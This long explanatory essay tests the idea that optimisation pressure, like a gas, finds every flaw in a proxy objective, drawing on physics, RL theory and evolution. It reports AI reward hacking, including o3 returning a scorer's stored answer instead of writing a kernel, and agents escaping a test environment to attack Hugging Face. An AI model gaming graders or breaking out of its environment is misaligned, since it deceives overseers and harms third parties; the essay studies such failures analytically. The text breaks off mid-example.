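# Where the physical-pressure metaphor for optimisation breaks down

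## What is the pressure metaphor, and how does a real gas find a leak?

The pressure metaphor is a common way to describe how AI training goes wrong. Training pushes a system towards a higher score, and the push finds flaws in the score much as a gas under pressure finds cracks in its container. People usually conclude that if a flaw exists, enough training will find it. Whether that follows depends on how closely training resembles a leaking gas, and on how gases leak, which is less simple than the metaphor suggests.

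An *optimiser* is any process that repeatedly changes something to raise its score. Gradient descent, reinforcement learning, biological evolution and picking the best of many samples all count. What the designer wants is usually hard to express as a number, so the score is generally a *proxy objective*, or stand-in. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre with a textbook on the subject, describes the problem as a system trained by reinforcement learning exploiting the difference between the true reward and the proxy reward.

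An *exploit* is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy objective without doing what the designer wants, and *reward hacking* is the use of an exploit by a system trained or run on a reward. DeepMind (2020) called this specification gaming and blamed the misspecified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. METR, an organisation that tests the most capable AI models, gives a clear example in *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*. It asked OpenAI's o3 to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The scoring program compared the kernel's output with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's code traced back through the running program to where the scorer stored that answer, and returned it.

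### What one step of an optimiser does

A neural network is a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. In gradient descent the computer measures the network's error on a batch of data and works out, for each parameter, how the error would change if that parameter rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The computer then moves every parameter a little way downhill:

new parameters = old parameters − step size × gradient

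Suppose the only parameter is w and the error is (w − 3)². At w = 0 the slope is −6, so with a step size of 0.1 the parameter moves to 0.6. The calculation uses only the error curve's slope at 0, so a much deeper dip at w = 50 would not change the step.

Reinforcement learning of the policy-gradient kind works on samples. A *policy* is the rule, here usually a language model, that gives each possible response a probability. In one step the computer draws some responses from the policy, a grader scores them, and the computer shifts the parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more probable and the others less. In symbols, with rewards r₁ to r_N for the sampled responses y₁ to y_N to a prompt x, and r̄ for their average, the parameters move in the direction

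(1/N) Σ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

where π(yᵢ | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response yᵢ, and ∇ log π is the change in the parameters that would raise it fastest. Take eight attempts at a coding problem. Seven fail the tests and score 0, and one cheats the tests and scores 1. The average is 1/8, so the cheat enters the sum with a weight of 7/8 and each honest failure with −1/8. If the cheat doesn't turn up among the eight, all the scores are 0, every weight is 0, and the step changes nothing at all, although the cheat would have worked.

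Evolutionary search needs no slopes. It scores each candidate in a population, discards the weaker ones, and replaces them with copies of the survivors, each with small random changes. The new candidates mostly resemble their parents.

No quantity called pressure appears in any of these procedures. "More optimisation pressure" could mean more steps, bigger steps, more samples per step, stricter selection, or a more capable model doing the sampling. These changes have different effects, and much of what goes wrong with the metaphor starts with treating them as the same.

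### The metaphor at full strength

*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) gives the fullest recent statement of the metaphor, using water instead of gas, and backs it with a serious argument. According to the essay, the behaviour developers want from a model is usually not the highest-scoring behaviour available. It is only metastable, like a ball resting in a hollow partway down a hillside. Developers start the model near the hollow and build walls around it by patching the grader or adding monitors. But a model acting over long tasks in complicated environments has an enormous number of possible actions, and so too many ways out of the hollow for anyone to block them all. The search also grows stronger every year. In the essay's analogy, water at low pressure is easy to contain, but people plugging leaks by hand will not keep up with pressure that rises exponentially.

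Patching one hole tends to send the search to a similar one. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes how, when a penalty excludes a bad plan X, the next-best option may be X′, the plan most like X that the penalty doesn't cover. In *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, as a model gets smarter during training, smaller and smaller "holes in the grader" become enough to tip it into reward hacking.

The strong form of the argument is roughly as follows. Every realistic proxy objective has too many flaws to list, and patching them moves the problem elsewhere. Because the search keeps getting stronger, the system will eventually exploit one of these flaws, and if it hasn't yet, the pressure has been too low.

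*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* doesn't fully hold to the claim that enough pressure will find even a small crack. It points out that even winning a game of Go has an exploit in principle, because somebody could hack the physical computer the game runs on, but that this route can lie so far from ordinary play that it is "effectively unreachable". Its main case is also a poor test of the claim. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By the essay's own account, the agents had a task that was impossible because the necessary files were missing, a verifier too crude to detect this, training in hacking, and practically no monitoring. With weaknesses this large, the incident tells us little about whether enough pressure would have got the agents through a small crack.

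### From monetary policy to machine learning

The word "pressure" was used in this sense before it was applied to AI. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply, usually choosing the measure of money that had moved most steadily with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had picked as targets, as he recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018). At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant this as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He later told an interviewer, quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for it than for perhaps hundreds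 of more serious articles.

Goodhart's pressure came from an authority trying to steer by a number, and the regularity broke down because people changed what they did. The people being controlled gain a reason to hit the target, and the authorities gain a reason to report that they have hit it. The regularities had been genuine, but Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that they depended on the institutions in force while the economists collected the data. Nothing in this account resembles a fluid probing a wall, since the bankers and their customers already knew where the target was.

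In AI safety, "pressure" came to mean something closer to a quantity. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the 1975 wording and applies it to systems that use a metric so heavily that further optimisation is useless or harmful. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) quotes it too, and describes optimisation as amplifying slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. It distinguishes four ways for a proxy to fail. The top scorers may owe part of their score to noise, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. Raising the proxy may do nothing for the goal, as when someone carries an umbrella to make it rain. Extreme scores may lie in a region where the old correlation no longer holds, or something may manipulate the proxy deliberately. Roughly speaking, the paper adds, these failures start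 to appear in that order as optimisation power increases, which already treats pressure as a scale with different failures starting at different points.

Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed a unit for this pressure ten years earlier, in 2008. His essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* describes an optimisation process as one that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible", and another essay from that year, *Optimization*, explains how to measure the squeeze. The number of all possible outcomes is divided by the number that are at least as good as the one achieved, and the base-2 logarithm of the result gives the measure in bits. An outcome that only one random pick in a million would match corresponds to about 20 bits. The measure describes how improbable a result is, but not how the process reached it. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if the measure ignores the time and the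 number of evaluations used, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries everything. Yudkowsky himself suggested dividing by the resources spent. Exhaustive search fits the pressure metaphor best, because it visits every possibility and therefore every flaw, but it is infeasible for anything as large as the set of possible computer programs.

Even when optimisation pressure can be measured exactly, more of it doesn't always do damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure used for selection as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is an error independent of it. They ask what happens to the correlation between M and G when only the top fraction α of candidates by M is kept, so that a smaller α means harder selection. If goal and error both follow a bell curve, the correlation among the survivors falls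 towards zero, but extremely slowly. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are much less rare, the correlation can turn negative and further selection harms the goal. For such thick tails, they suggest a rough limit: with an overall correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top 49 per cent can be counterproductive. By the same rule, selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. In this model, though, all the candidates are given in advance and only have to be ranked, so it helps show how bad the flaws in a measure are but not whether a search would find them.

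Some people in the field distrust the phrase. In *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, included "optimization pressure" in a long list of suggestive names, along with "reward", "agents" and "power-seeking". He drew on an old memo about programmers who call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND and then believe they have begun to build understanding. If they had used a label like G0034, they would have had to show that they had. Turner offers no separate argument against "optimization pressure", and readers disputed his larger claim that much of the case for AI accident risk comes down to word games. A commenter called mesaoptimizer made a sharper criticism, that people make a subtle mistake when they slide between "a pre-theoretic concept" like optimisation pressure and the actual process of gradient updates. The commenter admits making that mistake dozens of times,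 but still thinks vague terms are worth keeping because they can hold information that a stricter vocabulary would lose.

The pressure metaphor can also serve nearly the opposite purpose, with pressure keeping the system in the container instead of driving it out. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, written with Westover and Khandelwal, borrows from thermodynamics in this way. Developers supply the pressure by selecting for aligned behaviour, as a burner keeps a pot warm, and the worry is that this pressure may run out like the burner's fuel. If they select too hard against one set of alignment metrics, the models drift in ways that those metrics miss.

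### How a gas gets out

The pressure of a gas is the combined effect of a great many small blows. A molecule of mass m that hits a wall at speed v and bounces straight back gives the wall a momentum of 2mv. If the box has length L, the molecule returns to the same wall after a time 2L/v, so on average it pushes with a force of mv²/L. Adding up all N molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives the pressure

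P = N m⟨v²⟩ / V

where V is the volume of the box and ⟨v²⟩ the average square of the speed towards that wall. Temperature fixes the average: m⟨v²⟩ equals kT, with T the absolute temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, so P = NkT/V. Collisions between molecules keep scrambling their directions, which makes the average the same towards every wall. This is why a gas at rest presses equally in all directions. It doesn't press harder on a weak spot, and no molecule heads for the exit.

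If the wall has a small hole of area A, with a vacuum outside, then a molecule that would have struck that patch of wall goes through instead. Physicists call this effusion. The number of molecules that leave per second is just the number that would have hit the patch:

rate = PA / √(2πmkT)

The formula holds when the wall is thin and the hole is much smaller than the distance a molecule travels between collisions. For nitrogen at ordinary pressure and temperature, that distance is about 70 nanometres.

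A litre of nitrogen at 1 atmosphere and 300 kelvin, about room temperature, leaks very slowly through a square hole 10 nanometres on a side. The pressure is 101,325 pascals, the area of the hole is 10⁻¹⁶ square metres, the mass of a nitrogen molecule is 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, and kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With these values, about 3 × 10¹¹ molecules escape per second at first. The litre contains about 2.4 × 10²² molecules, so it would take about 2,700 years to empty at that rate. But the rate falls as the gas thins out. Half the nitrogen is gone after about 1,800 years and 99 per cent after about 12,000.

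A single molecule in a cubic one-litre box hits the walls some 7,000 times a second. The hole makes up about one part in 600 trillion of the walls' surface, so a molecule alone in the box would take about 2,700 years on average to escape. With a million molecules, the first escape would come after about a day. The gas has more than 10²² molecules, all moving at once, so the first one escapes after roughly 3 trillionths of a second even though none of them can detect the hole.

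The example also shows that "more pressure" is ambiguous, even for nitrogen. Doubling the amount of gas in the box doubles the number of molecules that escape each second, but the fraction that escapes per second stays the same because the box holds twice as many. Heating the box to four times its absolute temperature instead quadruples the pressure but only doubles the leak rate. Neither change makes a new hole. A container can also burst, as the one in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* eventually does, but bursting is a different process from leaking, because the wall fails under load and a new opening appears. Uses of the metaphor often conflate the two, which leads to a confidence that leaking alone doesn't justify.

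### Cracks that lead nowhere

Apart from slow diffusion through the solid itself, gas can leak through a wall only if a connected path of openings runs from the inside to the outside. Closed-cell foam is mostly empty space but still holds air, because each bubble has its own complete skin.

Percolation theory is the study of when such a chain exists. In a simple model, a thick wall is made of small cubes stacked in a regular grid, and each cube is independently empty with probability p and solid otherwise. Gas can pass between two empty cubes that share a face. When p is small, the empty cubes form isolated pockets. As p rises, the pockets merge, and at a definite value called the percolation threshold, about 0.31 for this grid, a connected path across the wall appears rather suddenly. A very thick wall that is 25 per cent empty will therefore almost certainly hold the gas, while one that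 is 35 per cent empty will almost certainly leak.

The 25 per cent wall may contain billions of cavities, some just under the inner surface, but none of them lets the gas through to the outside. Raising the pressure doesn't help unless it breaks the wall. A gas leaves only through cracks that connect the inside to the outside, so the slogan that a gas leaves by any crack is false even for gases. An inspector who counted the cavities without tracing how they join up couldn't tell whether the container would hold.

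### What the metaphor takes for granted

Anyone who argues from the nitrogen to an AI system assumes that the system shares several properties of the gas. Nitrogen molecules strike equal areas of wall equally often, whereas an optimiser starts in one place and tries things that are nearby or that its policy already makes likely. The flow of gas through a hole depends on the hole's area, so two holes of the same size in equally thin wall carry the same flow. A learning system, however, may reach one solution far more readily than another that scores just as well.

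Gas in the litre box strikes the walls about 10²⁶ times per second, and each strike is a trial that requires no added resources, whereas every sample in a training run uses compute. The nitrogen also doesn't stop after a fixed number of collisions, so even a tiny hole empties the box over thousands of years. The effusion formula assumes equilibrium, in which the molecules have mixed so thoroughly that how they entered makes no difference. A trained policy has such an equilibrium only under special conditions, and developers commonly stop training well before reaching it.

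Once these assumptions are open to doubt, "there is a flaw" and "the optimiser will use it" become separate claims, with others in between. An exploit is *present* if it exists somewhere in the space of possible behaviours, whether or not anything ever finds it. Mathematical proofs that proxy objectives have exploits generally show only that the exploits are present. An exploit is *reachable* if a given optimiser, from a given start and within a given budget, has a non-negligible chance of finding it. Reachability can therefore vary between models, and an exploit that is reachable in a million samples may not be reachable in a thousand. An exploit is *found* once the optimiser has produced it and the grader has rewarded it, and *dominant* once it makes up most of the system's behaviour wherever it is available.

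The nitrogen passes through these stages at very different speeds. A sealed cavity in the wall is present but never becomes reachable. The open hole is reachable from the start, and a molecule finds it within trillionths of a second, but most of the gas takes 1,800 years to leave through it. Reinforcement learning can go from finding an exploit to using it most of the time far faster, because rewarding an exploit makes it more likely to be sampled again, while a molecule that escapes does not widen the hole.

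## When would an optimiser behave exactly like a gas?

Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. With this penalty, training has an equilibrium described by a formula that physicists use for gases. If training reached this equilibrium, the final probabilities would depend only on the starting probabilities, the rewards and the size of the penalty. An exploit would then need little more than to exist for the optimiser to use it.

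### The penalty and the best policy

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the *KL divergence*. For a trained policy q and a starting policy π₀ it is

KL(q‖π₀) = Σ q(y) log( q(y) / π₀(y) )

where the sum runs over all responses y and the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. If q always gives a response that π₀ gave once in a million times, the KL divergence is log 1,000,000, or about 13.8. If π₀ never gave that response at all, it is infinite.

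The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β KL(q‖π₀)

A small β makes moving cheap. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a short derivation of the policy that maximises J. Since r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one:

J(q) = −β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / [π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)] )

The quantities in square brackets don't add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z, gives a proper policy:

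π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective becomes J(q) = −β KL(q‖π*) + β log Z. The last term doesn't depend on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest only when q equals π*.

Physicists call this the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. At equilibrium, the chance of finding a molecule in a state of energy E is proportional to exp(−E/kT). The two formulas match if the energy is minus the reward, kT is β, and π₀ is the share of the container's volume at each energy. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers in control theory and reinforcement learning derived the formula in the 2000s, and language-model researchers later largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats π₀ as a prior belief and exp(r/β) as the evidence, and also calls β a temperature.

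The nitrogen in a plain box is a trivial case of the formula. Every position in the box has the same energy, which corresponds to a grader that gives every response the same score, so π* equals π₀. The gas would do something like optimisation only if part of the container were lower in energy, such as a deep pit.

### One exploit in a million

Suppose a grader gives 1 to a single exploit and 0 to everything else, and the starting policy produces the exploit with probability 10⁻⁶. Its share of the optimal policy is

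10⁻⁶ exp(1/β) / (1 − 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁶ exp(1/β))

Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the exploit's share from about 2 per cent to 99.8 per cent, because the exponential factor grows from exp(10), about 22,000, to exp(20), about 485 million.

The jump is so large because using the exploit adds a nearly fixed amount of KL divergence. A policy that always used it would have a KL divergence of 13.8. At β = 0.1 the penalty for that is 1.38, which is more than the one point of reward the exploit gives, but at β = 0.05 the penalty is only 0.69. The optimal policy uses the exploit half the time at β ≈ 0.072.

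A rarer exploit needs a lower β, but not much lower. With a starting probability of 10⁻¹² the halfway point is β ≈ 0.036, and with 10⁻¹⁰⁰ it is about 0.0043. Only a starting probability of exactly zero keeps the exploit out at every β, and a language model's output layer gives every string of words a probability above zero. The pressure metaphor works in this case because, at equilibrium and with a low enough β, an exploit that outscores everything else takes over however rare it was at the start.

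It does have to outscore everything else. *GARDO* (2025), which deals with reward hacking in image generators, gives the odds between any two outputs a and b at the optimum:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

If the scores are equal, the last factor is 1 and the starting odds never change. If the example also included an honest solution that scores 1 and has a starting probability of 1 per cent, that solution would stay 10,000 times as common as the exploit at every β. This happens whenever the grader only checks whether a program passes its tests and the model can sometimes solve the problem honestly.

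*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves the same result for each prompt separately, and notes that a figure pooled over many prompts can still change. For example, half of the starting policy's answers to an easy prompt might pass, all honestly, while 1 per cent of its answers to a hard prompt pass, all by cheating. Cheats make up about 2 per cent of all passing answers at first. At a very low β, nearly every answer to both prompts passes, and cheats make up half of the passing answers. The whole rise comes from the hard prompt, where no honest answer passes.

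### Does training get there?

The derivation assumes that the optimiser can choose any policy and finds the best one. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, list three reasons real training falls short of its optimum. The network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are a finite sample, and the algorithm stops before it reaches the best parameters, often because developers want it to. The derivation also sums over every possible response, while a training run uses only the responses it samples and may never draw one with a probability of 10⁻⁶.

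Getting close to the equilibrium by sampling can take a very large number of samples. Soft best-of-n, for example, draws n responses from the starting policy and picks one with a probability proportional to exp(r/β). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the resulting distribution approaches π* as n grows, with a remaining KL divergence of at most log(1 + C/n), where C measures how unevenly exp(r/β) varies across the starting policy's responses. In the example at β = 0.05, C is about a million. With 1,000 samples the bound is 6.9, which guarantees very little, and lowering it to 0.01 takes about 100 million samples.

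There is also indirect evidence that trained language models don't settle at π*. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which taking the highest-scoring of n samples gave a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. No policy can earn more expected reward than π* at the same KL divergence, so this result suggests that the trained policies hadn't reached π*. The comparison isn't conclusive, because win rate isn't quite the same as expected reward.

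### Annealing, or cooling slowly enough

Simulated annealing is a search method that imitates the slow cooling of a solid. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, 1992) describes how it works on a minimisation problem. The computer holds one candidate solution and picks one of its neighbours at random. If the neighbour's objective value is no higher, the computer moves to it. If the value is higher by an amount Δ, the computer moves with probability exp(−Δ/T), where T is a temperature that the programmer lowers over time. The occasional uphill moves let the search escape solutions that are better than all their neighbours but not the best overall.

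If the temperature T stays fixed, and a chain of moves links every solution to every other, the search settles into a Boltzmann distribution with the objective function as energy. As T approaches zero, this distribution concentrates on the solutions with the lowest objective values. But at low temperatures the search takes an extremely long time to settle.

In *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* (1988), Hajek worked out how slow the cooling has to be. When the temperature at step t is c/log(1 + t), the probability of being at an optimal solution tends to 1 if and only if c is at least d, the depth of the deepest trap. This depth is the height the search must be able to climb to get from any solution to an optimal one.

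A rough argument explains the condition. The chance of escaping the deepest trap in one attempt is about exp(−d/T). With T = c/log t, this equals t to the power −d/c. Over unlimited time, the sum of these chances is infinite if d is no larger than c, so the search is bound to escape. If d is larger, the sum is finite and the search can stay trapped for ever.

Logarithmic cooling is very slow. With c = 1, the temperature reaches 0.1 after about 22,000 steps, 0.05 after about 485 million, and 0.02 after about 5 × 10²¹.

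The guarantee is also weaker than it looks. As Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis point out, a random walk that ignores the objective function will also eventually visit an optimal solution, and for very long runs its guarantee is better than annealing's. The constants in these results are often larger than the number of possible solutions, so the results don't show that annealing is faster than checking every solution. In practice people cool much faster, commonly by multiplying the temperature by a fixed factor at each stage, and the outcome then depends on the cooling schedule. In one comparison that Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis cite, on splitting a network into two parts, changing only the schedule changed the quality of the solution by as much as 10 per cent.

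### Evolution with rare mutations

Under some conditions, biological evolution has the same kind of equilibrium. *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (Sella and Hirsh, 2005) draws a precise mathematical analogy between certain evolutionary models and thermodynamic systems. Mutations must be rare enough that each one spreads through the whole population or dies out before the next arises. *A coarse-grained biophysical model of sequence evolution* gives this condition as nμN ≪ 1, where n is the number of DNA sites involved, μ is the mutation rate per site, and N is the effective population size, which determines how strongly chance affects the outcome. For 1,000 sites, a mutation rate of one in a billion and a population of 10,000, the product is 0.01.

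At any given time, nearly all members of such a population share one genotype, and the population steps from one genotype to the next. In the long run, the probability of finding it at genotype g is proportional to π₀(g) × W(g)^ν, where W is fitness, π₀ is the distribution that mutation alone would produce, and ν grows in proportion to population size. Because W^ν equals exp(ν log W), this is the formula for π* with log fitness as the reward and ν in place of 1/β.

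Larger populations are therefore "colder". *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* gives ν = 2N for a standard model of this kind. If mutation produces two genotypes equally often and one is 0.1 per cent fitter, the fitter one is about 7 times as likely as the other at equilibrium in a population of 1,000, and about 480 million times as likely in a population of 10,000.

Sella and Hirsh found that at this equilibrium, harmful mutations take over the population exactly as often as helpful ones do. The population keeps changing but no longer improves on average, so a population that is still adapting hasn't reached equilibrium.

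*Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* compares the model to an ideal gas because it leaves out interactions between mutations, as the ideal gas model leaves out interactions between molecules. This objection seems too strong, since the formula gives each whole genotype its own fitness and can therefore include those interactions. The paper's other objection, that population size can stand in for inverse temperature only while the environment stays fixed, is harder to dismiss. A fixed environment is a demanding assumption over the time that rare mutations need.

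### Which number is the pressure?

In all three cases the natural candidate for optimisation pressure is 1/β or its equivalent, with β playing the role of temperature. Heating a gas in a closed box raises its pressure, but raising β weakens the pull towards high scores, so strong optimisation pressure corresponds to a very low temperature.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines optimisation pressure as e^(−α), a number between 0 and 1, where α plays the same role as β. It tests two ways of turning α into a policy. A number like this depends on the units of the reward. If a grader marks out of 10 instead of out of 1, the same β has ten times the effect.

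Many papers use the KL divergence from the starting policy instead. It doesn't depend on the reward's units, but it measures only how far the policy has moved, not in which direction. A policy that always gives some useless response with a starting probability of 10⁻⁶ has moved by 13.8, as far as one that always uses the exploit. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes that the divergence still limits improvement, because the expected true reward can rise at most in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

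For best-of-n sampling, the obvious measure is n. Researchers commonly converted n into a KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 5.9 for n = 1,000. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula gives only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a fair coin where heads scores 1 and tails 0. Choosing heads whenever it appears moves the policy by at most log 2, about 0.69, however many times the coin is tossed, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the n samples almost certainly contain no duplicates. It can be far too high once n is large enough to draw the top-scoring response many times.

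Tied scores can also make the formula's figure far too high. In the one-in-a-million example, best-of-1,000 finds the exploit only 0.1 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random among responses that all score 0. The policy moves by about 0.006, a thousandth of what the formula gives.

When a grader's scores vary smoothly, n and 1/β can agree closely. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples, and finds that its KL divergence exceeds that of the matching Boltzmann policy by at most 0.007. But the agreement doesn't hold for rare exploits. The table compares a policy that has fully settled at β = 0.1 with best-of-1,000 on two graders.

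| Grader | Settled policy at β = 0.1 | Best of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy's scores lie evenly between 0 and 1 | average score 0.90, KL 1.3 | average score 0.999, KL 5.9 |
| An exploit of probability 10⁻⁶ scores 1, all else 0 | exploit in 2.2% of responses, KL 0.19 | exploit in 0.1% of responses, KL 0.006 |

On the smooth grader, best-of-1,000 is clearly the stronger optimiser. On the other grader, the settled policy uses the exploit more than 20 times as often as best-of-1,000 does. Which of the two applies more pressure therefore depends on what they are optimising. The settled policy gives weight to every response in proportion to its score and starting probability, including responses that no realistic sample would contain, whereas best-of-n can only choose among the responses it has drawn.

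The number of training steps works as a measure of optimisation pressure in one idealised case. Suppose each step multiplies the probability of every response by exp(ηr), with η a small constant, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After t steps the policy is π₀ exp(ηtr)/Z, so ηt plays exactly the role of 1/β. Real training steps update the policy using only sampled responses. With a KL penalty, extra steps also stop mattering once the policy has settled, so a million more at β = 0.1 would leave the exploit at 2 per cent.

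El-Mhamdi and Hoang used the selection quantile, which leaves out the search process. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extend that model to errors that depend on the goal. When the goal and the error both follow bell curves, harder selection keeps raising the goal as long as the goal varies more than the error, even while the goal's correlation with the proxy fades. In another of their examples, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be large where the goal is small, and harder selection drives the goal towards its minimum.

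Gas pressure pushes equally in all directions, but each of these quantities pushes towards higher scores. A lower β moves probability from low-scoring responses to high-scoring ones and doesn't change the relative odds of responses with equal scores. Best-of-n favours higher-ranked responses. Karwowski and colleagues describe the geometry for small decision problems, in which the possible policies form a many-sided solid and the reward is a fixed direction through it. Steepest ascent follows that direction until it meets a face of the solid, then slides along the faces towards a corner. Slightly different proxies can lead to different corners.

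### Does a gas optimise anything?

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting arrangements towards a much smaller set of target arrangements, even if something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling into a valley counts, and so does a tree. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't, because nudging one of them changes where they all come to rest.

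Two of Flint's examples come close to a leaking container, which the essay doesn't discuss. The first is a bottle cap that keeps water molecules inside a bottle, which some definitions would absurdly count as an optimiser. Flint rules it out because the molecules only stay in the set of arrangements where they began, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to return. The second is the whole universe turning into a nearly uniform gas. This change has a direction, but nearly all possible arrangements of matter already look like a uniform gas, so the target is hardly smaller than the starting range. Flint concludes that the universe is at most an "extremely weak" optimising system.

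Like the universe, the leaking nitrogen starts in a tiny fraction of the arrangements open to it, with all the gas inside the box. It ends spread through the room, as it would be in almost any arrangement picked at random, so the result scores about zero bits on Yudkowsky's measure. Training with a KL penalty, if it really does settle, instead narrows to the single policy π*, and would return there even if someone altered the policy halfway through.

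A reviewer of the essay objected that the definition leaves out learning, and so would also cover spreading bacteria and runaway global warming. It would cover some gases too, such as nitrogen cold enough to condense, which runs down to the lowest point of its container and does so again after a shake.

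## Does an optimiser that searches nearby miss distant exploits?

Where a search began makes no difference at equilibrium, but most searches stop long before reaching equilibrium, partly because they move in small steps. Gradient descent and evolution are both local searches, which compare the current solution only with nearby ones at each step.

Local search divides the space of solutions into basins, each a set of starting points from which small improving steps lead to the same final solution. The easiest route from one solution to another is the one whose worst point is least bad, and the barrier is how much worse that point is than the starting solution. Biologists draw fitness as height, so they call the low ground between two peaks a fitness valley.

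### An exploit behind a valley

Suppose a solution is just a whole number from 0 to 9, and the grader gives these scores:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |

The intended solution is the peak at 3, and the exploit is the higher peak at 9. A hill-climber starts at 0, tries a neighbour one place away at each step, and moves only if the score rises. It soon reaches 3 and stays there however many more steps it takes, because both neighbours score only 4. It would have to jump at least five places at once to cross the valley. If it had started at 6, the same procedure would have ended at the exploit.

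A noisy search eventually crosses the valley. Under the rule used in simulated annealing, a search at temperature T accepts a drop of Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). The barrier here is 4, because the score has to fall from 6 to 2. Starting from the intended peak, the search takes on average about 330 steps to reach the exploit at T = 1, about 12,600 at T = 0.5, and about 36 million at T = 0.25. The crossing rate is roughly proportional to exp(−4/T), so it falls exponentially with the height of the barrier. Doubling every score in the table makes the valley twice as deep and raises the average at T = 0.5 to about 36 million steps.

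Lowering the temperature makes the exploit harder to reach but more dominant at equilibrium. At T = 1, a search at equilibrium would be at the exploit about 55 times as often as at the intended peak. At T = 0.25 the ratio would be nearly 9 million, but a run of 100,000 steps would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of reaching the exploit. The nitrogen leaving through an open hole has no such barrier to cross.

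Whether there is a valley depends partly on the search method. Suppose the computer scores each position by the average of all positions within three places of it. The averages at positions 3 to 6 are then 3.1, 4.0, 4.9 and 5.7, so the valley disappears and small steps lead from the intended peak towards the exploit. But averaging can also hide an exploit, because a lone position that scores 10 among zeros would average only 1.4.

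### Close in weights, far apart in behaviour

Two neural networks can be close in their weights (their parameters) or in their behaviour (the probabilities they assign to responses). A small change in weights can change behaviour a great deal. For example, if a language model always picks the most likely next word and two words are almost tied, a tiny change in weights can reverse their order, and all the text that follows may be different.

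In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), reinforcement learning updates that often took up less than a kilobyte gave nearly the same performance as adjusting the whole model. This worked only with reinforcement learning and only on large models. Large changes in behaviour evidently don't require updates that take up much space, though a small update can still move a model far from where it started, since each of its few numbers can change a lot.

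The common reinforcement learning methods limit changes in behaviour instead. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) compares each token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the sample (a token is a word or part of a word). Once a rewarded token has become more likely by a set factor, commonly 1.2, PPO stops pushing its probability up until the next round of sampling. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that compares responses to the same prompt, usually applies the same limit, which is called clipping.

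Clipping slows a policy's movement towards a distant exploit but doesn't block it. If an exploit depends on a single token with a probability of one in a million, and that probability can rise by only 20 per cent per round, the token needs about 76 rounds to become nearly certain, even if the model samples it every time. The limit is much looser for a long response. If each of 100 tokens becomes 20 per cent more likely, the whole response becomes about 83 million times as likely. Updates aimed at other tokens can also push a token's probability past the limit.

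### The bug in Q*bert

Atari games provide an early example of an exploit that some searches found and others missed. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, tested evolution strategies, which make many copies of a network, add random noise to each copy's weights, and move the original towards the copies that score best. They used a basic version from the 1970s on a network of about 1.7 million weights that chose joystick moves from the screen image. In each round, 798 noisy copies played one game each, and the algorithm combined the best 50. They compared this with a newer version from OpenAI, which estimates a gradient from the ranking of all the copies. They trained each method three times on each of eight games, using 400 processors for ten hours per run.

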